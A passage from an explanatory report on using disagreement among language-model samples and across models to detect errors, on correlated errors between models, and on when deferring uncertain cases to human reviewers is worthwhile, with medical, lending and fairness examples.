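2. Compare the next answer with one representative of each group, using a language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies another.
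3. Add the answer to a group if the implication holds in both directions. Otherwise, start a new group. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses this rule.
4. Repeat until every answer has a group, then divide the size of the largest group by n to get the vote share.
5. Predict if the vote share reaches the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

Many researchers replace the vote share with semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out.

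Suppose ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 70%. The ensemble predicts, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. If the program puts three of the seven matching answers in a separate group because they are long-winded, the largest group shrinks to four and the entropy rises to 1.28. The ensemble then abstains because of a disagreement that doesn't exist, which reduces coverage. If the program instead merges the two dissenting answers with the seven, the vote share rises to 90%, and false agreement of this kind can let errors through.

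Ready-made tools for comparing answers often rate contradictory answers as similar or correct answers as different. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several of these tools on 1,000 pairs of answers at a time. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers and compares those, gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Sentences that name different capitals, for example, still share most of their words and their topic. Language-inference models gave correct answers of very different lengths an average similarity of only 0.29.

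Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder that also reads the question. They measured the benefit with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. The best version of their method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. They trained the encoder on answers that another language model had marked right or wrong, and assumed that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is not true of questions with several good answers.

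A language model can also group the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts the model to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris" and "Paris" count as the same vote. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate on short factual questions. Most of the errors came from splitting wordy refusals into separate groups.

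More elaborate grouping can perform worse than exact matching. When Chejarla replaced exact matching with a language-inference model on two collections of short answers, the AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.026. In a check of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. The groups can also depend on which answer starts each group. For example, "2000" is compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which contradict each other. Comparing every answer only with the one the system would deliver avoids this problem.

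The simplest precaution is to ask for a short final answer in a fixed format. If that isn't possible, the builder should check by hand some pairs of answers that the program merged and some that it kept separate.

### What repeated sampling catches

In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from an ACL student workshop, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They drew five samples from each model for every prompt, at temperature 0.7.

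| | Cases | Wrong majority answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five samples agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

The unanimity rule would give 81% coverage and cut the error rate from about 19% to 9.5%. But 40 of the 101 errors would remain, because the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

The result probably overstates how well repeated sampling works. For 30 of the prompts, such as a request for a list in a certain format, the program checked whether each output followed the instruction and counted "followed" and "not followed" as the votes, instead of comparing the outputs themselves. A builder with such a checker can reject outputs that fail. These prompts account for 30 of the 101 errors, and disagreement detected errors on them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680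 on arithmetic problems. The 520 cases also reuse the same 130 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 520 separate questions would.

Results vary more on medical questions. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, drawing ten samples per question and measuring the entropy of the answers. The last column shows how much accuracy rose when the system answered only the half of the questions with the most agreement.

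| Questions | Sample size | AUROC | Accuracy gain at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 1,559 | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 1,040 | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,990 | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency department decisions) | 1,930 | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from abstaining at random, so the samples were useful for deciding when to abstain. Taking a majority vote of the ten samples changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, so they were almost no help in improving the answers.

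The results differ between rows because errors were more repeatable on some tasks than on others. On the patient records, samples agreed with each other 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong. On the emergency department decisions, the figures were 83% and 79%, so agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can help sort cases, but its absence can't show that an answer is correct, because it misses confident, reproducible errors, which matter most in a clinic. Abstaining also gained only four or five points, even though it left half of the questions unanswered.

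A more consistent model can make the problem worse. In Ding's main study, 53 students each drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in all. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Abstaining on the rest lowered the error rate of its majority answers only from 52% to 48%. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, but only 36% of those majority answers were wrong. A few of the official answers may be wrong, which would make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

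Agreement is also a weak signal of error on questions that involve widespread misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy over five samples.

### Comparing a model with others

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at the ICLR conference, studied these repeated errors. Their score has two parts. For a given question, let

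- W = 1 − the average similarity between the model's own answers,
- T = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and other models' answers.

W is the disagreement within the model, and T − W is the additional disagreement between models. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that answer. Then W is 0, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal the error, but T − W is 0.6.

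The final score is the sum of the two parts, W + (T − W), which equals T. So the method measures how much a model's answers differ from those of the other models. Splitting the score shows where the disagreement comes from but doesn't change which answers the system withholds.

The main experiments used five models with seven to nine billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The ten tasks included question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarising. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within the model, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference faded as disagreement within the model increased.

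This finding conflicts with an earlier method by Xue and colleagues, which consults a second model only when the first one's samples disagree. That saves computation but skips the second model when the samples agree, which is when repeated sampling can't detect an error. Chejarla tested a version that drew three samples and consulted another model only if they differed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.805 with about 3.5 calls per question. A design that always used one answer from the model, one to a reworded prompt and one from another company's model reached 0.852 with three calls.

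To compare their score fairly with repeated sampling, Hamidieh and colleagues used two answers from each of the five models for their score and ten answers from one model for repeated sampling. Their score's AUROC was higher on average for every task than with repeated sampling, by 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents, by 0.14 on questions within a conversation and by 0.13 on translation. On a separate set of factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

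The gains are smaller at the coverage a real system might use.

| Task | Accuracy at 80% coverage, ten samples of one model | Accuracy at 80% coverage, two samples of each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Trivia questions | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| German–English translation | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Arithmetic problems | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

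At 90% coverage, the combined score was slightly worse than repeated sampling on four of the ten tasks. It improved the area under the error–coverage curve on all ten, so it must provide much of its benefit at lower coverage.

The score works best when a question has one right answer that most models know, because the models then agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. On summaries, two models can both be right and still write very different texts, so disagreement is a weaker sign of error. The method also misses mistakes that all the models have learned, which may be one reason its gains on common misconceptions were small. Another language model decided which answers were correct, so its errors may have affected the results.

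### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they chose among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

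Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. So replacing every member of an ensemble with a better model may reduce errors, but all members will probably share a larger fraction of the remaining errors.

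Newer measurements also mostly show that language models make similar errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77.

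The count by Kim, Garg and colleagues leaves out questions that only one of two models gets wrong, although an abstaining ensemble avoids those errors too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes them by measuring the share of answer pairs with at least one error in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 12%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. At least one is then wrong on 28% of questions, and they share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so the measure is about 26%. An ensemble that requires agreement would still let through 7.2 errors per 100 questions.

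Correlated errors reduce a panel's effective size, the number of independent members it is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the correlation formula given earlier, the panel's effective size is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

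Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent models (1/0.391). The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

Abstaining still helped in Kohli's panel. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right, well above the models' 72% accuracy. But they were unanimously wrong on 29 items, which would almost never happen with nine independent models of the same accuracy. Some of these errors are debatable, because the true labels came from a majority of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the items.

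An ensemble's effective size can't predict how often all its models will be wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Voting among the models can't get those 17 right, but an ensemble that abstains can withhold an answer if their wrong answers differ.

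Voting can also discard correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Combining commercial and open-weight models may help more than combining commercial models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading commercial models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models. The correlation between a leading commercial model and an open-weight one was 0.07. A pair of commercial models from different companies is equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and a mixed pair to about 1.9. However, the open-weight models were less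 accurate, and the more independent panel's vote wasn't always more accurate.

### Ten samples or three models

A company that wants to answer short factual questions automatically and defer the doubtful ones can sample one model ten times or ask three models from different companies once each. At the November 2026 list prices in Chejarla's study, answering 1,000 questions once each costs about 7 cents, averaged over the eight models.

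| | Ten samples of one model | One answer from each of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 questions | $0.71 | About $0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.829 | Probably about 0.85 |
| Meaning of a unanimous vote | The model nearly always gives this answer | Three separately trained models give this answer |
| Vote test at α = 0.05 | Passes with nine matching answers | Can't pass, since 3 to 0 has a p-value of 0.25 |

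Chejarla didn't test one answer from each of three companies' models, so the 0.85 comes from the closest design, which used three calls and a reworded prompt. Its lead of 0.023 over ten samples (95% interval 0.016 to 0.032) is unlikely to be due to chance. On a seventh collection, which Chejarla added after settling on the design, the lead was 0.049. The design accepted 70% of questions and let through 16% of the errors, which gives a selective error of about 5.4%.

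The pairwise figures also put an upper bound on the error when three models must all agree. The first model is right on about 76 of 100 questions, and a second model of similar quality agrees with about 70 of those right answers and 6 wrong ones. Adding a third model can only remove answers from that set. If the third model also disagrees with about six of the first model's right answers, at least 64 right answers remain, with at most 6 wrong ones. The selective error is then at most about 8.5%, at a coverage between 64% and 76%.

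Three models are therefore the better choice here, and they cost less than a third as much. This saves only 50 cents per 1,000 questions, but the saving would matter with models that write long chains of reasoning before each answer.

The advantage depends on having other models of similar quality. For the two smallest models in the study, a single check against another small model detected errors less well than five samples from the model itself. Ten samples from one model are also the right choice if the company wants to know how stable its own model's answers are, since comparing three different models doesn't measure that.

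The company can also combine the approaches. Using two samples from its own model and one from another company's gave an AUROC of 0.849 at $0.21 per 1,000 questions, again better than ten samples of one model. The best design in the study used four calls, with two models each answering the original and the reworded prompt. It had an AUROC of 0.869 and cost $0.28 per 1,000 questions.

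## Deciding whether human review is justified

When an ensemble abstains, someone still has to decide the case. A bank that defers a tenth of its loan applications gains only if its staff decide those applications better than the ensemble's majority vote would have, and by enough to pay for their time.

### The deferral test

For a given case, let e be the probability that the majority vote is wrong, r the probability that the reviewer is wrong, L the harm from a wrong answer and c the cost of the review, including any harm from delay. Deferring is worthwhile if

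r × L + c < e × L,

or, put differently, if c/L < e − r.

On the census data, random forests gave predictions for about 77% of people, with an error rate of 8%, and deferred the rest. Their majority vote was probably wrong on about 40% of the deferred cases, so using it for everyone would then give an error rate of 15.4%. The table shows what happens if people decide the deferred cases instead, for three assumed levels of reviewer error.

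| Reviewer's error rate on deferred cases | Errors avoided per 100 reviews | Highest cost at which a review pays | Error rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 20% of the cost of an error | 10.8% |
| 35% | 5 | 5% of the cost of an error | 14.2% |
| 45% | −5 | None | 16.5% |

The third reviewer does harm even if the review is free. The selective error is 8% in every row, so a builder can't use it to tell which of the three situations applies.

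Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases assumes a fixed penalty for each rejection. If the penalty for a review is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the rule sends a case to review when the model's chance of error exceeds 10%. That threshold is right only if the reviewer never errs. If the reviewer errs on 20% of the cases, the threshold should be 30% (10% + 20%). Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, survey learning-to-defer methods, which replace the fixed penalty with the reviewer's own expected loss. That loss can include a penalty for asking, even when the reviewer's answer is right.

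If some errors are worse than others, the test should compare expected harm instead of error rates. A reviewer who makes fewer errors than the ensemble can still do more harm by missing more tumours.

### When reviewers are short of time

Suppose the hospital's radiologists can review only 100 of the 200 scans on which its five models disagree. The majority vote is wrong on 37.5% of the 120 scans with a 4 to 1 vote and on 43.8% of the 80 scans with a 3 to 2 vote. Suppose also that the radiologists err on 20% of the 4 to 1 scans and 35% of the 3 to 2 scans, because the scans that divide the models most are also harder for people.

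If the radiologists start with the most disputed scans, they review all 80 of the 3 to 2 votes and 20 of the 4 to 1 votes. This avoids about 80 × 0.088 + 20 × 0.175 = 10.5 errors. Reviewing 100 of the 4 to 1 votes instead avoids 17.5. The hospital should therefore rank scans by e − r, the expected improvement, rather than by disagreement. If some scans take longer to review, it should divide the improvement by the minutes each review takes.

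Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 proof by Okati and colleagues that the best possible rule is a cutoff on this kind of score, which estimates whether the human is more likely to be right than the model. The score is hard to estimate because human answers usually exist for only a small sample of cases. A builder may therefore have to settle for one estimate per group, such as all cases where the models split 4 to 1.

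Limited capacity also affects whether a review is justified. Once the radiologists are fully booked, each additional review displaces another, and the benefit lost may be worth far more than the radiologist's time.

### The reviewers in the ensemble studies

The main studies of abstaining ensembles did not measure r. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that experts review cases with low agreement, but they tested models on stored images and did not assess clinical decisions or patient outcomes. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reviewer labels every diverted case correctly, although they acknowledge that reviews are expensive and experts may be scarce.

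The benefit of review in their main example depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are perfect. With ten models, 31% of the paraphrase questions went to review, but 21% of the errors were on questions that did not. If the majority answer is wrong on about 14% of all questions, as it is for the full pool of 100 models, then about 3 errors per 100 questions escape review and the other 11 are among the 31 questions reviewed. Perfect reviewers would therefore cut the error rate from 14% to 3%. Reviewers who err on 20% of the questions they review would cut it only to about 9%, and reviewers who err on about 36% would not reduce it at all.

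### How well people do on disputed cases

The most direct evidence comes from cancer scans. In *Prediction Variability to Identify Reduced AI Performance in Cancer Diagnosis*, Alves, Bosma and colleagues (2023) used existing algorithms for pancreatic, prostate and lung scans, and scored each case by how much the predictions varied within an ensemble. For lung nodules, they also compared the AI with 11 clinical readers.

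| Lung nodules | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions vary little | 80% | 78% |
| Predictions vary a lot | 50% | 68% |

On the disputed nodules, the clinicians' error rate was 18 percentage points lower than the AI's (e − r = 0.18), so review is justified if it costs less than 18% of what an error costs. On the undisputed nodules, the clinicians were no more accurate than the AI. Their accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on disputed nodules than on undisputed ones, so a hospital that used their average accuracy in the deferral test would overestimate the benefit of reviewing disputed nodules.

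If a fifth of the nodules are disputed, the AI alone is right on 74%, the clinicians alone on 76%, and the combination on about 78%. The combination's lead over the clinicians alone is small enough to be due to chance, but it requires the clinicians to read only a fifth as many nodules.

*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (2025) is less encouraging. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues ran 15 models on 1,612 past prostate scans from three hospitals. The models came from three training runs on each of five splits of the training data. The simulation kept the AI's reading when the standard deviation of the models' predictions was low, and otherwise used the radiologist's original reading.

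The AI could read 20% of the scans at one hospital and 10% at another while the combined system found statistically significantly more cancers than the radiologists alone. But this required accepting a fall of ten percentage points in specificity, the share of patients without clinically significant cancer whom the system correctly clears. When only a five-point fall was allowed, the improvement was no longer statistically significant at any hospital. If specificity fell by the full ten points at the first hospital, about 51 more of its 514 patients without clinically significant cancer would get a false alarm, and radiologists would have 138 fewer scans to read.

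The radiologists' error rates also differed widely. Counting both missed cancers and false alarms, they were about 36% at the first hospital, 38% at the second and 17% at the third. These figures cover all scans, not just the disputed ones, and most of the errors were false alarms. The real rates may be higher, because patients whom the radiologists cleared had no biopsy and were counted as healthy. With the same ensemble and e, deferral could pass the test at the third hospital and fail it at the second.

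Fransen and colleagues also compared disagreement with average confidence as a signal for deferral. The AI did slightly better on scans with low disagreement than on scans with high average confidence, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also wasn't made at equal coverage, because the disagreement rule accepted about a third of the scans and the confidence rule about two thirds.

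### How a deferral affects the reviewer

A reviewer who knows that an AI has abstained may decide differently from one working alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs because an ensemble's score fell within a range where it was unreliable, not because the ensemble's members disagreed.

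Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and on 61.9% when they were told that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when they expect a difficult image. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions.

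Even without seeing the prediction, participants were right only about half the time on the photographs the AI got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On those it got right, they scored about 66%. People and models found the same images difficult, so reviewers may help least on the images the ensemble gets wrong. The experiment was designed so that the AI was right on exactly half of the photographs, but it was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred. The participants' real advantage over the AI was therefore only a few percentage points.

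In a medical experiment, a message about deferral changed which errors people made. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the AI "defers to you" in place of its unreliable predictions.

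The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers decisions where the AI's prediction was unreliable in this sense.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |

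Deferring prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions caused, but not the missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions for which they saw a prediction may have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before, but by only 2 points among those who had.

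The clinicians saw only some of the AI's predictions for a patient. An ensemble that gives no answer about a deferred case is closer to the wildlife experiment, where the message helped. But Jabbour and colleagues' figures show why r, the reviewers' error rate, has to be measured on people who know about the deferral. If the ensemble errs on 40% of the deferred cases, reviewers who err on 38% would do slightly better than it, while reviewers who err on 45% would do worse.

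A builder can measure r in a pilot:

1. Draw a random sample of deferred cases for which the true answer is known from an independent source, such as a biopsy.
2. Give them to the people who will do the reviews, with the same message, information and time limit as in real use.
3. Compare their answers with the majority vote on the same cases, counting each type of error separately.

The pilot needs more cases to detect a smaller difference in error rate between the reviewers and the ensemble. If they give different answers on 35% of the deferred cases, a pilot of about 65 deferred cases has an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference. Having the same chance of detecting a five-point difference requires about 1,100 cases.

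### Routing by other signals

Most studies that divide work between people and AI don't use disagreement between models to decide who handles which case. Their results apply to ensembles only if disagreement would pick out similar cases.

Several of these studies concern breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues used about 41,500 past mammograms from the Netherlands. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

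In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the AI decided 38% of the examinations. The hybrid system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled about as many women for further tests. It measured confidence by the entropy of the AI's average output for the most suspicious region, rather than by a vote among separately trained models. On the uncertain examinations, the AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists at the same specificity, which makes deferring those examinations worthwhile.

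Another approach is to send people the cases the AI finds most suspicious. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an AI scored 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 1 to 10. If radiologists had read only those with scores of 6 or more, they would have read half as many, and detection would have fallen from 0.61% to 0.60%, a loss of about a dozen cancers. Reading only those with a score of 10 would have lowered detection to 0.53%, a loss of nearly 100 cancers. When the Dutch researchers required a similar rule to match the radiologists' detection rate, it sent 91% of examinations to radiologists.

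These studies measure workload in examinations rather than hours, which can overstate the time saved because the hard cases left for people take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferral would reduce the monthly work on wildlife photographs from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, but the same estimate allows only one second for an easy photograph. With easy photographs counted at one second each, the original work would take about 33 hours. Deferral would still save most of that time, but the saving would be about 30 hours a month instead of 299.

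Learning to defer can reduce the number of reviews further. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added information about the model's uncertainty to such a method. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the modified method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

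*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver disease that cut the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early fibrosis, which favours routing each case to whichever does better on it. The study also discusses CoDoC, an earlier system that uses an AI's confidence scores to combine the AI's strengths with radiologists' strengths.

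Sending hard cases to people isn't always best. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse, with the AI deciding the cases that radiologists marked as uncertain. The four radiologists, who had two to five years of experience in mammography, read 300 cases each. This arrangement worked better than the radiologists reading alone. However, part of the improvement may come from the other cases, because the radiologists could revise those readings after seeing the AI's output. They were also fairly inexperienced, so specialists might have gained less.

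### Who gets deferred

An ensemble can abstain more often on one group of people than on another. When Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on the census data, the models disagreed more about men than women. The average gap in self-consistency was 0.127, so two models disagreed about men up to 13 percentage points more often than about women. On the COMPAS data, self-consistency was practically the same for both racial groups.

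Groups with equal abstention rates may still benefit unequally. Jones and colleagues reported in 2020 that selective prediction can widen accuracy gaps between groups. This can happen when models share errors, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a majority vote on everyone | 12% | 12% |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective error | 5% | 11% |
| Error rate of the majority vote on deferred cases | 40% | 16% |
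| Overall error rate if reviewers err on 20% of deferred cases | 8% | 12.8% |

In group B, the models mostly make the same mistakes, so disagreement does little to identify wrong answers. Review improves decisions for group A and makes them slightly worse for group B. The builder would miss this if they applied the deferral test only to the two groups combined.

In the COMPAS results, simple ensembling lowered the false positive rate for both racial groups but slightly widened the gap between their rates, from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

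The deferral test can also mislead when the recorded outcomes are faulty, because both e and r measure errors against them. If the records are biased against a group, a reviewer who shares the bias will look accurate. Self-consistency doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, which Cooper and colleagues see as an advantage because those outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

Whether deferral is a burden depends on what it replaces. In the Dutch mammography study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score. The system would send them to two radiologists, as current practice already does, so they would be no worse off. But extra scrutiny can do harm. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* notes that double reading can increase false positives, that the resulting anxiety can last up to three years, and that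 women who have had a false alarm are less likely to return for screening.

In other settings, accepted cases are treated better than deferred ones. If a bank approves some loans in a minute but takes two weeks over deferred applications, the group with more deferrals waits longer, even if the final decisions are equally accurate. Organisations should therefore compare abstention rates, waiting times and error rates after review across groups.

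### Is a person owed a decision that isn't arbitrary?

Some people would defer disputed cases even if reviewers were no more accurate than the ensemble. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision with serious consequences for someone should rest on reasons that concern that person.
2. If equally good models split evenly on a case, what settles a single model's answer is the random seed or the sample of training records.
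3. Neither of these is a reason that concerns the person.
4. The organisation should therefore not act on the answer.

Lockfisch and colleagues make a version of this argument about patients, whose treatment may depend on which model a hospital happened to choose. They add that choosing the best model would not be arbitrary, but that no model is best when many are equally good. Cooper and colleagues' view that a split vote gives only a weak justification leads to the same conclusion.

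The philosophers Creel and Hellman replied in 2022 that isolated arbitrariness is not in itself wrong. If two equally good applicants compete for one job, tossing a coin wrongs neither. Arbitrariness is more concerning when the same person meets the same arbitrary refusal everywhere. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that disagreement between models can help prevent such systemic exclusion, though they consider disagreement a serious risk in medicine.

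This objection also applies to majority voting. Suppose 60% of the models a pipeline trains would refuse a certain applicant. If ten banks each train their own model, the probability that all ten refuse is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If they all follow the majority vote of one large ensemble, all ten will refuse. The ensemble makes the applicant's result stable, but the applicant may be better off with separate models. An ensemble that abstains would pass the application to ten different loan officers, who may not all reach the same decision.

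That variety is also the main weakness of the case for review. In *An ensemble machine learning model based on magnetic resonance imaging features*, two experienced radiologists independently read scans for deep endometriosis. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About half of the patients had the disease, so the radiologists probably disagreed on nearly 30% of all patients. In the Dutch study, the first reader saw nothing suspicious in the one cancer that the AI would have confidently missed, but the second reader did. When a scan is disputed, review can make the patient's result depend on who is on duty instead of on a random seed.

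One argument for human review is that a radiologist, unlike a model in the ensemble, can give reasons, order another test or listen to the patient. This is a good argument if the review actually includes such things. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on the same file the models saw offers little of this, so the moral case for deferral is weak. If such reviewers err on 45% of deferred cases and the ensemble would err on 40%, deferring on principle means five more wrong decisions per 100 people deferred, and the organisation should be able to explain to them why it does so.

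The wishes of the people affected matter too. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, but under the tested system the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. An organisation can respect this preference without claiming that human review improves accuracy.

### Alternatives to review

The deferral test extends to any number of options. The builder multiplies each option's error rate by the harm from an error, adds the option's cost, and chooses the option with the lowest total. In this invented example, the harm from an error is 1.

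| What happens to a disputed case | Error rate | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority vote stands | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| A larger model decides | 30% | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| A person reviews the same records | 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The patient has another test | 5% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The extra test is the better choice here, although it costs three times as much as a review. Ruggieri and Pugnana give additional test results as an example of information that human experts can use and models can't. Some of the benefit of review may therefore come from the new information, and a hospital could order the test directly whenever its models disagree.

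Improving the model is a one-time expense, but each human review adds to the cost. A hospital using Lockfisch and colleagues' larger network would defer fewer breast ultrasounds but about as many chest X-rays. More training data can also reduce disagreement, particularly for models trained on a few hundred records. After any such change, the builder has to measure e and r again, because the cases on which the models still disagree may be harder for people too.

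Assigning a default outcome to every disputed case is the cheapest option, and it can be the best one when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a missed tumour has a harm of 1, an unnecessary recall has a harm of 0.1, and 30% of the disputed scans show a tumour. Recalling every patient with a disputed scan then has an expected harm of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 per patient. If a reviewer instead misjudges 20% of the scans with a tumour and 20% of those without, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.074 per patient, before counting the cost of the review.

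A default treats all disputed cases alike, so their outcomes don't depend on the random seed or the choice of reviewer. But if a bank's default is to refuse a loan, every abstention becomes a refusal, and a group on which the models often disagree gets fewer loans. A default that favours the person affected, such as releasing a defendant, avoids that problem but may shift the risk to others.

Some outcomes are nearly impossible to predict from the information in the case file. More training data won't help with these cases, and neither will a reviewer who sees only the same information. If no further test exists, as with many predictions of reoffending, the remaining choice is mostly which default decision to use, and that depends on which error does more harm.
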